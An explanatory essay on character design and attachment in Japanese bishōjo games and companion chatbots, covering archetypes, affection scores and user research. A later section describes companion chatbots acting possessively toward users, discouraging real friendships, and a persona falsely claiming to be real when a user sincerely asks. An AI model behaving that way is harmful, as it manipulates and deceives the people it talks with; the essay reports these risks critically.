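# Character design and attachment in bishōjo games and AI companions

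## What bishōjo games and companion chatbots are

Bishōjo games ("beautiful girl games") are Japanese video games about interaction with attractive drawn female characters. Companion chatbots are conversational AI products that people use as a friend or partner. The games go back to the early 1980s, while the chatbots became common only in the 2020s, but both depend on making a person care about a character who does not exist. Game makers worked on that problem for about four decades, using drawings, voices, scores and calendars, and many of their techniques now appear in companion apps.

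### Forms and history of the games

The genre has two main forms. In a dating sim, the player divides a fixed stretch of game time, such as three school years, between study, sport and dates. These choices raise or lower the protagonist's statistics, and the player wins a character's affection through good statistics and the right answers in conversation. In a visual novel, the player mostly reads text over still pictures, often with recorded voices, and at a few points makes a choice that determines which branch the story follows. Otome games ("maiden games") are the counterpart for women, usually with a heroine and several male love interests. Historians generally count *Angelique* (1994), by an all-woman team at the publisher Koei, as the first otome game.

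Bishōjo games include explicit and all-ages titles. Sometimes one game has two editions, an explicit one for personal computers and a cut one for consoles. The explicit titles have drawn criticism for decades, especially because artists often draw the characters as school pupils.

Koei also published one of the earliest commercial titles, *Night Life*, in April 1982. It was an explicit program for home computers, with black-and-white outline pictures, and Koei marketed it as an aid for couples. JAST's *Tenshitachi no Gogo* ("Angels' Afternoon"), released in May 1985, was closer to the later genre. It was an explicit adventure game in which the player typed commands or picked them from a list and progressed by talking to the characters. The characters had the proportions of anime (Japanese animation), with large eyes and a tiny nose and mouth, as they did in nearly all later games.

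The dating sim emerged in 1992 with ELF's *Dōkyūsei*, which relied on events that happen at particular times. Two years later, Konami's *Tokimeki Memorial* brought the genre to a mass audience without explicit content. Also in 1992, bishōjo game makers founded an industry body to set rules on content and packaging because they feared that government censorship would otherwise put them out of business.

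Meanwhile other studios were giving players less to do. Chunsoft's *Otogirisō* (1992) was a horror story that players read on a television screen. Leaf's *Shizuku* (1996), the first commercial title labelled a "visual novel", had fewer choices and endings than its predecessors so that the plot would hold together. Leaf's *To Heart* (1997) and Key's *Kanon* (1999) applied the same method to romance. Fans came to call some of these titles *nakigē*, or "crying games", because they made players cry. A character can therefore move people deeply without being able to hold a conversation, so a comparison with chatbots needs separate evidence that conversation adds to the bond or its danger.

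### What the player sees

The player sees through the eyes of a male protagonist who rarely appears on screen. Galbraith describes the rest of the display in *Bishōjo Games*, an article in the journal *Game Studies*. The background is a still image that changes when the protagonist goes somewhere else, and the makers reuse backgrounds across scenes. When he meets one of the female characters, her picture appears in front of the background. She has an exaggerated hairstyle, a costume and a personality that distinguish her from the others, and she switches between a few poses to suit the text. On-screen text gives the dialogue, the protagonist's thoughts and a description of the place. The main female characters usually have voice actors, but the protagonist does not.

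Occasionally the text gives the player a choice. It may look trivial, such as whom to sit with at lunch, but it can decide which character's story the player follows. Galbraith cites the researcher Emily Taylor, who found games with fewer than ten choices in all, games where the first came an hour or more into play, and gaps of half an hour between choices. Afterwards players go back and choose differently to see the other branches, and finishing one branch may unlock new scenes or another character. The protagonist, whom Taylor calls an "empty shell", has so little personality that players can treat what the characters tell him as meant for themselves.

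Bishōjo games are cheap to produce. According to Galbraith, four or five people can make one and sell several thousand copies, and a very popular one might sell 150,000. Galbraith's figures from 2009 put the Japanese market for erotic computer games, of which bishōjo games are the most popular type, at 25 billion yen a year. Between 200,000 and 300,000 devoted players bought games regularly, at 7,000 to 10,000 yen each. These figures probably leave out much of the audience for the all-ages console titles. Even so, the games had a much smaller audience than chatbots have reached.

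### How a companion chatbot writes a reply

A visual novel's writer finishes every line before the player buys the game. A companion chatbot's replies come from a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what text is likely to come next. Much of the chatbot's behavior also depends on other software that the company running it adds around the model.

When a user types that they have just come home from work, the software first puts together one long document. It begins with the system prompt, which contains hidden instructions for the model. These describe the persona (the character's name, history, personality and manner) and usually include rules about what to avoid. Stored notes about the user may come next, for example that they dislike their manager and have a job interview on Thursday. The conversation so far follows, and the new message comes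 last.

The model processes this document and calculates a probability for every possible next fragment, which is a word or part of a word. The software adds one of the likelier fragments to the document and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces an end-of-message marker. The added fragments, in order, form the reply. Since the notes mention an interview, a question about it is a likely continuation, and it will look to the user as if the character remembered.

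The model itself normally stays the same between messages. The character is continuous because of the text that the software sends with each message. A model can take in only so much text at once, so in a relationship that runs for months the software has to drop or summarise the older parts, and the company decides what it keeps. Some products make the record a feature. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports that a companion on Nika AI writes a journal entry about the conversation, including its "feelings", once the conversation has passed fifty exchanges. The company can also train the model further on examples of the replies it prefers, so a warm or flirtatious manner need not come from the system prompt. Because the choice of fragments in a reply is partly random, the same message may get different answers at different times.

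### Products and users

Dedicated companion apps sell the relationship itself. Replika, on the market since 2017, centres on one character, which the user customises and which appears as an animated figure in its own room. On platforms for user-made characters, the best known being Character.AI, users write personas and other users choose which to talk to. General assistants such as ChatGPT are built for tasks, but some people use them as companions. These categories overlap. For example, the anime-style companion Ani is part of the app for Grok, the general chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

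*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), which mapped more than 130 apps, also found the boundaries of the category unclear. The study was meant to cover products that offer a single companion, but most apps that advertise companionship allow several characters, so the researchers widened their search. HiWaifu, one of the five most popular apps in the final selection, clearly draws on Japanese character culture. It offers mainly anime characters and role-play scenarios, has a "character marketplace", and takes its name from "waifu", a fan word for a beloved fictional woman.

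Users also blur the categories. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 heavy users of Replika and ChatGPT and interviewed 30. People mostly used each product as it was marketed, but some had Replika help with their writing and some confided in ChatGPT. A count of companion apps therefore misses people who confide in general-purpose chatbots. Even so, the number of active companion apps grew from 16 in 2022 to 86 in 2024 and 337 by July 2025, according to figures cited by Rauh and colleagues.

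Estimates of how many people use companion chatbots vary. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a Harvard Business School working paper, gives 28 million active users for Character.AI, 4 million for Chai, 2.5 million for Replika and over 660 million for XiaoIce, a Chinese chatbot. Manoli and colleagues report more than 30 million Replika users by August 2024. The two Replika figures almost certainly count different things, and the larger one probably includes everyone who ever opened an account.

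Surveys avoid that problem, but their results depend on what counts as companionship. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup poll of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. De Freitas cites a spring 2025 survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17, in which 72% had tried an AI companion at least once but only 13% used one daily. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) covers Americans aged 9 to 12, but its headline figure combines companions with chatbots of every kind, so it cannot show how many children have a companion.

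According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant social or emotional interactions with language models. This definition is broad enough to include people who ask ChatGPT about important life decisions. A third of the group, or about 9% of adults online, consider the AI a friend. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026) examines these relationships in detail. Its sample, taken in May 2026, consisted of 1,000 people who already used AI for emotional or social purposes, so its percentages describe companion users rather than the public.

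### Engagement, attachment and dependence

Figures like these measure contact with a product. They don't show how much the character matters to users or whether users are worse off for that contact.

Engagement is measured use, such as session length, number of messages or return visits. Manoli and colleagues surveyed only people who had used Replika or ChatGPT for more than three hours a week for at least a month. That is high engagement, but hours of use don't show whether someone is drafting a novel or in love with the chatbot.

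Attachment is an emotional bond in which a person seeks closeness to someone or something and feels distress at its loss. De Freitas takes four markers of it from attachment theory, which psychologists first developed to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers. A person stays close to the attachment figure, suffers when separated from it, turns to it for comfort and gains confidence from it to do other things. De Freitas describes a study that asked Replika users to imagine losing their companion, and then a pet or another favourite thing, including an app, a car or a game character. The users expected to mourn the companion more than anything on the list except the pet. This result fits attachment better than fondness for a product. However, the users were only predicting their grief, and they had chosen Replika. Devoted players of bishōjo games might well rank a game character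 higher.

Dependence is use that a person struggles to reduce and that displaces other needs or causes harm. An example is a teenager who keeps deleting an app, reinstalls it within days and chats so late that schoolwork suffers. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) analyzes Reddit posts about teenagers' overreliance on Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT and Janitor AI. One of its themes is emotional dependence and how it affects offline relationships and well-being. People who post about a problem aren't representative of all users, so such posts can show that dependence occurs but can't show how common it is.

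A person can be attached without being dependent, as most pet owners are, and De Freitas argues that attachment to a chatbot can do good. In *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025), some teenagers described the chatbot as steadier and more responsive than the people in their lives. Such a chatbot may support a teenager who has no reliable adult around, but it may take the place of friends for another. Survey data do not show which is more common. Gallup found more loneliness among young people who use AI as a friend, but could not tell whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first.

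"Parasocial relationship" is the older term for a one-sided bond with a media figure or character who does not know the person. A fan who grieves for a dead basketball player has one. So does the player of a visual novel, though the heroine talks to the player's stand-in and reacts to the player's choices. Her writers fixed those reactions in advance, and they are the same for everyone who makes the same choice.

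Researchers disagree about whether the term still fits a chatbot. Rauh and colleagues use it for companion apps, while De Freitas contrasts the one-way bond with a celebrity with the "reciprocal" exchange that a companion offers. De Freitas also compares objects, celebrities, pets, humans and AI companions on seven features that should strengthen a bond, including constant availability, apparent empathy and the ability to make people want to give care. In this comparison, which is argued rather than measured, only AI companions have all seven. It doesn't cover game characters. A visual-novel heroine would count as available by its definitions, and her story often puts her in need of care, but she can respond to the player only where her writers placed a choice. A chatbot responds to whatever the user types and may bring up last week's conversation. Even so, Manoli and colleagues found people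 who were deeply attached to a chatbot but denied that it had "real" human qualities such as sentience.

The same design devices may carry different risks when the character can converse and remember. If the risk comes mainly from the devices, such as scores that reward daily visits or characters who sulk when the player stays away, then four decades of bishōjo games should already provide evidence of it. But a good safety record for the games would be weak evidence that companion chatbots are safe if the risk comes from conversation and memory.

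## Character types, drawing and voice

Players can guess a good deal about a heroine from her picture, before they see any score or calendar. A girl with blonde twin tails and folded arms will probably be rude to the hero at first and devoted to him by the end. Makers of bishōjo games count on players to know such conventions, and many people who write personas for companion chatbots count on their users in the same way.

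### Azuma's database

The best-known account of how designers build such characters is the critic Hiroki Azuma's *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals* (2001, English translation 2009). Otaku are devoted fans of anime, manga (Japanese comics) and games. According to Azuma, older otaku followed a series largely for its fictional world, with its wars, machines and politics. In the 1990s many fans came to care more about the characters, and saw each one as a set of separable elements, such as cat ears, glasses, a maid's costume, a clumsy streak or a made-up word at the end of every sentence. Azuma calls these *moe* elements, from the word for the affection people feel towards a fictional character. The "database" is the whole stock of these elements, which fans know from hundreds of earlier characters and designers use to make new ones.

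Azuma's main example is Dejiko, a girl who first appeared in 1998 as a mascot for a chain of shops selling anime and game goods. At first she had no story. She had green hair, cat ears, large bells and a maid's costume, and she came to end her sentences with "nyo". Fans had seen elements like these before, and they liked the combination so much that she soon had her own anime and games. Fans also sorted characters by such elements, and on TINAMI, a Japanese search site for drawings, they could search for cat ears or maid costumes.

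Recombining familiar character elements suits small studios. A designer can start with a temperament, add the hair, clothes and speech that usually go with it, and then change one element so that the character is not a copy. Players recognise most of her at once and need to learn only what is different. Galbraith argues that players also learn which elements move them and can return to the database for more of the same feeling.

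Liu, Pei and Zhu (2026), in *From Pixels to Personas*, used data on more than 27,000 anime titles from MyAnimeList, a fan review site, whereas Azuma argued from examples. They used a language model to reduce fans' descriptions of each character to a few personality words, then grouped characters with similar words into eight types, including "Energetic Extroverts", "Kind Caregivers" and "Arrogant Tsunderes". They also trained a program to guess a character's type from the picture alone. It was right about 41% of the time, compared with 23% for always guessing the most common type. Designers seem to match looks to temperament, though a picture is often not enough to identify a character's type. Part of the pattern may come from the fans who wrote the descriptions, since they already think in words like "tsundere".

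### Three archetypes

*Tsundere* combines *tsuntsun*, "prickly", and *deredere*, "lovestruck". Artists often give the tsundere long twin tails, sharp upturned eyes and a combative pose. She calls the hero an idiot, but she also makes him lunch and insists she just had food left over. When he thanks her, she looks away, and the artist adds a blush that contradicts whatever she says next. Taiga Aisaka, from the romantic comedy *Toradora!*, is one of the most typical tsunderes in the data Liu and colleagues analysed.

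The player enjoys the contrast, which fans call *gap moe*. A player who knows the type reads each insult as a sign of affection, so even the early, hostile scenes are pleasant. The heroine's later warmth seems meant for the hero alone because she shows it to nobody else. On MyAnimeList, users name Arrogant Tsunderes and Reserved Introverts as favourites more often per character than other types, although both groups are small. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because a mostly male audience is choosing among mostly female characters. Both types may also appeal because they hide their feelings at first, which gives the audience something to find out.

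The first half of *yandere* comes from *yanderu*, "to be ill", and refers to mental illness. The yandere usually looks gentle, with long neat hair and a soft smile, because the type depends on the player trusting her. At first she seems merely attentive. She remembers everything the hero says, cooks for him and waits for him after work or school. Later she follows him, reads his messages and threatens the women around him, and the artist removes the highlights from her eyes and puts the upper half of her face in shadow. *School Days* (2005), in which some of the player's choices lead a jealous heroine to commit murder, helped make the type famous. Players can enjoy both the horror story and being the most important thing in someone's life, largely because the danger stays in the game.

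The childhood friend (*osananajimi*) often has the plainest design in the cast, with hair of ordinary length and colour, perhaps a ribbon, and sometimes an apron. She wakes the hero in the morning, knows what he likes to eat and scolds him for being lazy. Akari Kamigishi in *To Heart* is a standard example. The type appeals to players because she knows and accepts them without their having to earn it. Writers can establish this in minutes. When she mentions a promise they made at the age of six, a player who has just met her gains ten years of shared history. In *Tokimeki Memorial*, the main heroine, Shiori Fujisaki, is also the hero's neighbour and childhood friend, but she accepts only a boy who does well at nearly everything.

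Tastes differ, so a game with several contrasting heroines can appeal to more people than a game with one. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of potential buyers would fall for any given heroine. If a game has five heroines, and liking one has no bearing on liking another, about 83% of buyers (1 − 0.7⁵) would fall for at least one. Five versions of the same heroine would still appeal to only about 30%, because the same buyers would like them all. This is why designers want the character types to differ widely.

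Contrast between heroines also gives people a reason to play again. Galbraith reports that Azuma thought a larger cast and more storylines set these games apart from anime. A player who goes back for another heroine becomes in effect a different suitor, and Azuma wrote of players taking on "multiple personalities". Companies can also sell figurines and computer accessories of each heroine to the players who like her best.

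### Drawing and voice

Most of the acting in a bishōjo game comes from each heroine's few still poses. The same downcast look can be used in a scene about a lost umbrella or one about a dying mother, because the text and voice make the context clear. When Galbraith described the industry in 2011, makers preferred hand-drawn pictures to three-dimensional models because the drawings cost less and looked better close up. Only the largest companies paid for animation.

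The anime scholar Thomas LaMarre also starts from small budgets to explain why such stills can move people. Television anime has few drawings per second, so animators cannot express much through smooth movement. Instead, they put the feeling into the character's design, which they show in still shots and close-ups. LaMarre calls the results "soulful bodies", meaning bodies that carry emotional or spiritual qualities on the surface. For Galbraith, the heroines of bishōjo games are the clearest case. They hardly move, so players must be able to see what they feel in the drawing itself.

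Enormous eyes help an artist show emotion because they leave room for tears, reflections and shrinking pupils, and a few strokes can change a character's mood. Galbraith cites a close-up from *Clannad* (2004), a crying game by Key, in which the heroine's eyes brim with tears. The hero of *Clannad* has more personality than most heroes, but he is less expressive than she is.

Only the heroines have voice actors, so players hear a heroine's feelings in her voice but have to imagine the hero's. If the hero spoke in a stranger's voice, players might find it harder to take the heroine's words as meant for them.

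It is less clear how much the drawing matters compared with the personality. Liu and colleagues conclude that looks matter more for a character's popularity, and that soft, rounded, feminine faces do especially well. In their model combining both, visual features ranked above personality features. But when they used two statistical methods to predict popularity from each kind of information separately, the results were mixed. The simpler method predicted better from pictures than from personality, while the more flexible one did slightly better with personality. Basic facts, such as how popular the anime was and whether the character had a main role, predicted popularity better than either. The data therefore don't settle whether looks or personality matter more to players, and designers of successful characters usually make both appealing.

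### The same recipe as a chatbot persona

On Character.AI, users with no training in art or writing build characters from similar parts. Lee and Joseph (2026), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected over two million English greetings from the site between July 2024 and January 2025. A greeting is the character's opening message, which sets the scene for both the user and the language model. Creators can also write a short description that serves as a subtitle, and a longer one of up to 500 typed characters about the character's traits, history and mannerisms. The largest field, the "definition", holds up to 32,000 typed characters of free text.

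Here is an invented definition for a tsundere: "Mika, 26, owns the bakery downstairs. Sharp-tongued. Gives the user free bread and claims it was going stale. Changes the subject when complimented. Warms up very slowly." A game designer would choose the same elements, with "Warms up very slowly" taking the place of a storyline. A visual novel writer would turn them into finished scenes, while an AI companion's model improvises from them.

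Few creators write even that much. Lee and Joseph found that only 33% of characters had a long description and only 4% had a definition. The 1.6% of characters that accounted for over 80% of all interactions may be more detailed, but many others consist of little more than a name, a picture and an opening line. This can work because language models learn from text that includes a lot of fan writing. A model trained on thousands of tsundere scenes can produce the excuses about leftover food from the word "tsundere" alone. In Azuma's terms, much of the database is now in the model, and the creator only has to name an element.

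The site's content overlaps heavily with anime and games. By a cautious estimate, a quarter of the characters came from an existing fictional world or a real celebrity. Among these, animated series, including anime, drew 39% of the interactions and video games 17%. One of the 15 most popular themes was adopting a human–cat hybrid, so cat-eared characters remain popular. Rude characters are popular too. Four of the ten most-used characters greet the user with an insult or a threat. Three of them are famous from anime or games, which may explain their popularity better than their rudeness does. That explanation doesn't apply to the fourth, "Alice the Bully", who bumps into the user, calls them a dweeb and has had 259 million chats.

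Some creators put the whole archetype into the character's subtitle. *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* (Bhat, 2025) lists the top results of searches on Character.AI. A search for "girlfriend" brought up an ex-girlfriend described as "Rude, secretly wants you back", which fits the tsundere type. It also brought up a "Kiredere Girlfriend", a smart, strict and short-tempered character whose label has the same *-dere* ending as tsundere. A search for "boyfriend" brought up "Aggressive, possessive boyfriend" and "Murderer Boyfriend", who both closely resemble the yandere.

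Software can now supply the drawing and the voice as well. An image generator can show the character in any pose or place, so a creator is no longer limited to a few stills. For *Character style and relational judgments in human–AI romance*, Niu, She and colleagues (2026) made a set of artificial partners almost entirely with such tools. A language model wrote the profiles and scripts, a speech program read them out, and a video generator animated the still pictures. The researchers gave the anime characters lighter, more youthful voices and the lifelike characters more natural ones, because a voice that doesn't fit a face can make people uneasy.

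Niu and colleagues showed each of 134 participants, aged 17 to 24, four 30-second introductions by possible partners of the opposite sex: an anime character, a three-dimensional cartoon, a lifelike artificial human and a real person. Participants trusted the real person most. When they rated the four as long-term partners, the real person had a clear advantage over the cartoon and the artificial human, but not over the anime character. Women reported more intimacy towards the anime man in particular. The study used only one character of each style for each sex, so the women may have liked that particular man (a student specialising in basketball) rather than anime men in general. Participants also did not talk with the characters. Even so, they could imagine a relationship with someone who was obviously drawn.

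### When "possessive" is an instruction

In a visual novel, "possessive" describes how a heroine treats the protagonist. A writer has decided whom she is jealous of and what she does about it, and the rival is also fictional. If she locks the door, the player can load an earlier save. The plot usually shows the harm her jealousy causes, often in a bad ending.

In a persona, the same word affects how the model treats the user. Suppose a user tells a "possessive boyfriend" about plans to see a friend called Sam on Friday. In most stories, a possessive boyfriend would be hurt or suspicious, or ask his partner to stay in, so the model will probably produce something similar. If the software has stored a note about the evening, the character may bring Sam up again next week. By following its instructions, the chatbot has discouraged a real friendship, even if nobody at the company wanted this.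 The conversation also continues without an ending in which the jealousy has consequences.

The user may have chosen the character for this trait, and may also be playing a part. If Sam is invented too, the situation is close to the game's. But a user can move from a made-up life to a real one within a single message, while the instruction stays the same. Companion chatbots have behaved possessively towards their users, and the instructions for Grok's companion Ani reportedly called for jealousy.

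Bhat argues that people on Character.AI experience intimacy with a character as a real connection with psychological consequences, rather than as fictional play. The argument is based on an anonymous survey of 344 users, some of whom described compulsive use, confusion about boundaries and chatbots replacing other emotional support. A survey like this can show that some users stop experiencing the intimacy as fiction, but not how many do or whether possessive characters cause this more often than kind ones.

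### What players want from the heroine

Critics who worry about these characters usually assume that players want power over them. Galbraith reports that Emily Taylor argued this about bishōjo games. In Taylor's reading, the hero always controls himself and the women he meets. He strips each woman of her apparent power to reveal her "true form", which is weak and wants to be subordinate. The games satisfy a longing for simple relationships, in which women have no needs or expectations and may even enjoy a man's faults.

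The archetypes partly support this reading. The tsundere's hostility turns into devotion, and the childhood friend asks for very little. But Shiori Fujisaki has many expectations, and players spend a lot of time trying to meet them.

Azuma sees a different pleasure in the games. In a published discussion with the psychiatrist Tamaki Saitō and the critic Mari Kotani, he argued that they centre on relationships rather than possession, and that in many of them "the target of empathy is the girl". Players want to lose control of their feelings, which is why crying games found an audience. The drawing and voice acting fit this view. The heroine has the close-ups and the voice, while the hero is nearly a blank, so a player looking for someone to feel with will find only her. The critic Akira Akagi had earlier made a similar point about manga and games in which only the women show emotion.

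Galbraith leans towards Azuma's view. He adds that many of the character designers are women, among them Itaru Hinoue, who drew the heroines of *Kanon* and *Clannad*, and concludes that the characters are not simply male fetishes. But a woman can design what male buyers want, so the designers' gender is weak evidence about the players. It is harder to tell what a player feels when the heroine cries. He may share her grief, enjoy being the one who can end it, or both. The game is the same in each case, so it doesn't show which he feels, and Taylor and Azuma both argue mainly from the games.

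Fans' own statements don't clearly support either side. *Fictosexuality, Fictoromance, and Fictophilia*, a study of online discussions about love for fictional characters, quotes a fan who finds anime characters comforting because they can never hurt or betray anyone. The fan adds that "at least you are in total control". Taylor would expect this emphasis on control, but here it serves more to protect an insecure person from rejection than to dominate anyone.

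On Character.AI the balance of power is often the reverse of what Taylor describes. Lee and Joseph compared the words that greetings use for "you" with the words they use for everyone else, and had two graduate students judge samples of greetings. They found that the greetings often portrayed the user as less powerful and more feminine than the other characters. Many people evidently enjoy a story in which someone else is in charge. These users differ from the mostly male players Taylor and Azuma had in mind, so the finding does not refute Taylor's reading of the older games. But a fantasy of male control cannot explain the appeal of chatbot characters in general.

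### Which traits go with love

*You would not download a soulmate*, a study by Connor Leshner and colleagues, gives more direct evidence. It surveyed 977 anime fans who said they had a waifu or a husbando, the male equivalent, as described in Dolan (2026), *Psychology study sheds light on the phenomenon of waifus and husbandos*. About 78% of the fans were men, and the average age was around 26. On seven-point scales, they rated how far they had chosen the character for looks, personality, role in the story and similarity to themselves, and how much emotional connection, sexual attraction and genuine love they felt.

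Fans who put more weight on looks reported more sexual attraction, while personality and similarity were associated with a stronger emotional connection. All three predicted love, which suggests that a character has to appeal in several ways at once. Men reported more sexual attraction than women, who reported more emotional connection.

A character's role in the story predicted none of the three feelings. Dolan takes this to mean that a minor character can inspire as much love as a lead, which would be good news for designers of large casts. However, fans rated how much the role mattered to them, which doesn't measure the character's time on screen. The same team's *Preliminary Results of the 2023 Anime Survey*, which asked about the same four reasons and probably drew on the same fans, found that on average fans ranked personality first, followed by role and looks, and rated similarity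 below the midpoint of the scale. So fans do say that the role matters, but those who say it most strongly don't love the character more, whereas the smaller number who cite similarity do report stronger love.

The study took place at a single point in time, so the love may have come first and led fans to notice how alike they and the character were. The sample was also mostly Western and made up of anime fans in general rather than players. In the *Preliminary Results of the 2024 Anime Survey*, only 38.7% of 1,605 fans had ever played a dating sim or an otome game, and those who had played them did so rarely. Yet 46.8% had a waifu or husbando, and most of them likened the connection to a wish for a romantic relationship. Fewer wanted a friend, and fewer still wanted a sexual relationship. This fits Azuma's emphasis on relationships better than it fits a simple wish for possession, although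 people can want a romance on their own terms.

These fans had mostly fallen for characters who could not answer them. Leshner told Dolan that being drawn to a character after many hours of anime is "functionally similar" to talking with a chatbot, except that the chatbot can feel more responsive and may allow more customisation. The survey shows that good design can produce love without conversation, but it does not show how much a reply would add, because it did not compare these fans with chatbot users.

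### Fiction as fiction

Saitō also argues that players want fiction, and that characters belong to a "fictional context" that fans deliberately keep apart from everyday life. Galbraith agrees that players know they want fiction, and that the heroine attracts them partly because she does not exist. Players do not see her as a substitute for a real woman, and they are not looking for a real woman who resembles her.

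Galbraith (2021), in *The Ethics of Affect*, tested this idea through fieldwork in Akihabara, a Tokyo district known for its anime and game shops. When Galbraith asked a companion in a game shop whether the character on a cover was real, the man found the question silly and said he responded to her as a human but wanted "a girl like her, a cartoon". Galbraith develops an "ethics of moe" from such encounters, in which players' strong feelings for characters lead them to keep drawing lines between fiction and reality and between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Galbraith thinks this practice discourages harm to human beings. Many people reject that defence for explicit games whose characters look young, and several countries have taken legal action to ban such material. Fieldwork can record where players draw these lines, but it can't establish that the games make anyone less likely to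 harm people.

Western fans seem to hold a similar norm. When the survey team asked fans how someone could take an interest too far, one of their main answers was blurring fantasy and reality. In 2024, the fans rated their own tendency to do this below the midpoint, on average.

A chatbot that says it is real challenges Saitō's claim that people desire fiction as fiction. If the claim is right, users should either be unmoved by the statement or take it as part of the act. Some probably do, such as the deeply attached people in Manoli and colleagues' study who denied that their chatbot was sentient. But Lee and Joseph cite earlier research in which users' beliefs ranged from seeing the AI as something like a diary to seeing it as fully conscious. They also cite studies of Replika in which, contrary to what Saitō would predict, people who saw it as more humanlike were more deeply attached,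 sometimes to the point of emotional dependence.

Part of the difference is who raises the subject. A visual novel's heroine may insist unprompted that she is real, but every buyer reads the same line. A chatbot user can, after months of conversation, sincerely ask whether the character is real. If the persona is a 26-year-old baker, "of course I'm real" is the reply that fits the character. A user who is role-playing will take it as good acting, but one who really wanted to know gets a false answer. A drawn face might still remind the user that the character is invented, but a natural voice or a plain text message does not.

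Players in Akihabara also talked with each other about their favourite characters in shops, in cafés and at events, where friends could laugh at a silly question about what was real. Someone who confides in a chatbot in private may have only the chatbot to ask about what is real.

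## Affection scores and unlocked rewards

Dating sims use an affection score to track a player's progress in winning over a heroine. The score measures how much she likes the player and controls what the player can unlock. Some companion chatbots keep a similar score, but a language model may assign the points.

### How the score works

The program stores one number for each heroine. When the player does something that concerns her, the program looks up how much she likes it and changes her score by that amount. If the result falls outside the allowed range, the program moves it back to the nearest limit. On a scale from 0 to 100, the rule is:

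new score = min(100, max(0, old score + change))

The program then compares the new score with a list of thresholds. Passing one may unlock a scene, a date or an ending.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Haruka is a quiet girl who paints, and her score starts at 20. She accepts dates at 40 or above. On the last day of the game she declares her love if her score is at least 90 and the hero's art statistic is at least 60.

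| Event | Change | Haruka's score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hero walks home with her | +8 | 28 | She still turns down dates |
| He gives her a sketchbook for her birthday | +15 | 43 | She accepts a date |
| He takes her to a loud concert | −6 | 37 | She turns down the next date |
| Many good dates later | | 95 | |
| He takes her to a gallery | +8 | 100 | The program discards 3 points |

If the hero's art statistic is only 55 on the last day, he doesn't get the ending, even with a perfect affection score. The upper limit prevents a player from piling up points with Haruka in the first year and then ignoring her for the rest of the game.

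The same action can have a different value for each heroine, so the concert that bored Haruka might delight the singer in the next class. Character types help players predict these preferences. A player who sees paint on Haruka's sleeve can guess that she would prefer the gallery.

### *Tokimeki Memorial*

Konami released *Tokimeki Memorial* in 1994 for the PC Engine, a Japanese games console, and expected little from it. According to PC Gamer's *Everyone's still in love with Tokimeki Memorial*, the company printed few copies and barely advertised the game, but it sold a million. Merchandise reportedly brought in 10 billion yen in the first four years.

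The game covers three years of high school. Each week the player chooses an activity for the hero, such as studying, exercising, working on his appearance or resting. The activity raises some of his statistics and may lower others, by partly random amounts. On Sundays and holidays he can go on dates, which he arranges by telephone. Date 'em Ups' *The Dating Sim Definition Dilemma* (2022) traces this structure to "raising sims" such as *Princess Maker 2*, in which the player acts as a parent or teacher and plans a child's timetable.

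Date 'em Ups describes how these rules can produce an unscripted story. A player wants to impress the girls in the sports clubs, so the hero exercises for weeks and his schoolwork suffers. Before the exams, the player makes him study every day and overlooks his health and stress. The night before the first exam, he burns out. He fails, the girl he likes thinks less of him, and he cannot improve any other statistic until he has rested. All of this comes from the player's weekly choices and some bad luck, except for a short scene with the girl afterwards.

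The statistics also affect whom the hero meets. One girl may notice him because he exercises, and another because he reads. Every girl can turn him down, and most want him to make some effort and take an interest in their lives, though Shiori Fujisaki demands far more. If a girl likes him enough by graduation day, and he meets her other requirements, she confesses her love under a tree on the school grounds.

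The best-known rule in the game is the "bomb". Besides affection, the program tracks how hurt each girl feels, which rises when the hero neglects her. Once her hurt is high enough, a bomb icon appears beside her on the screen where the hero's friend Yoshio reports what the girls think of him. The player can remove the bomb by taking her on a date. If the player waits too long, the bomb explodes, which means that she has spread bad rumours about the hero. Every girl's affection then falls, including that of the girl he has been courting.

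The bomb prevents a player from giving all his attention to one heroine. It also makes success harder to manage, because a hero with high statistics meets more girls, any of whom can become a bomb. If he knows eight girls and has one free day a week, he can take each on a date only once every eight weeks. PC Gamer describes having three annoyed girls and time to phone only one. Some players keep certain statistics low so that they don't meet more girls than they can look after.

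The bomb has mixed effects on attachment. Because of it, the girls seem to talk to each other when the hero is not there, which makes the school feel inhabited. But he also has to date girls he has no interest in, just to protect his score with someone else.

### Two meters in *True Love Story*

In *Tokimeki Memorial*, the hero spends two or three minutes at a time with a girl before the player goes back to the timetable. ASCII's *True Love Story* (1996) turned the conversation into a game. When a girl agrees to walk home from school with the hero, the player chooses from about 30 topics, and each choice raises or lowers a "heartthrob meter" that measures her interest in the current conversation. A separate "love meter" measures the whole relationship.

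If the heartthrob meter is high, the player can use it to ask for a date or to raise the love meter permanently. He can also try another topic first, at the risk of choosing badly. Later games in the series added a bonus for several good choices in a row.

With two meters, a girl who is fond of the hero can still be bored by him on a particular afternoon, which a single score cannot easily represent. The system also rewards the player for paying attention to what she has just responded to, as a real conversation would, although the player still picks every topic from a menu.

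### Why a score might build attachment

Players have to work for affection in these games, and people often value what they have worked on. In experiments on the IKEA effect, people who had assembled a plain storage box offered more money for it than others offered for an identical ready-made one. Date 'em Ups similarly argues that dating sim players feel each run belongs to them, even a failed one, because it resulted from their own decisions.

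Uncertainty may help too. If a heroine can refuse, her acceptance seems to mean something, and a player who does not know whether she will come to the phone has a reason to care about the call. A visible score adds the pleasure of getting closer to a goal. Customers with a coffee shop loyalty card tend to buy coffee more often as they near the free cup, and a player a few points short of a date may well play another week for similar reasons.

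None of this shows that scores make people love a character. Findings about storage boxes may not apply to heroines, and a player may put in the effort because he was already fond of the character. Crying games such as *Kanon* also produced strong feelings without giving players a timetable to manage.

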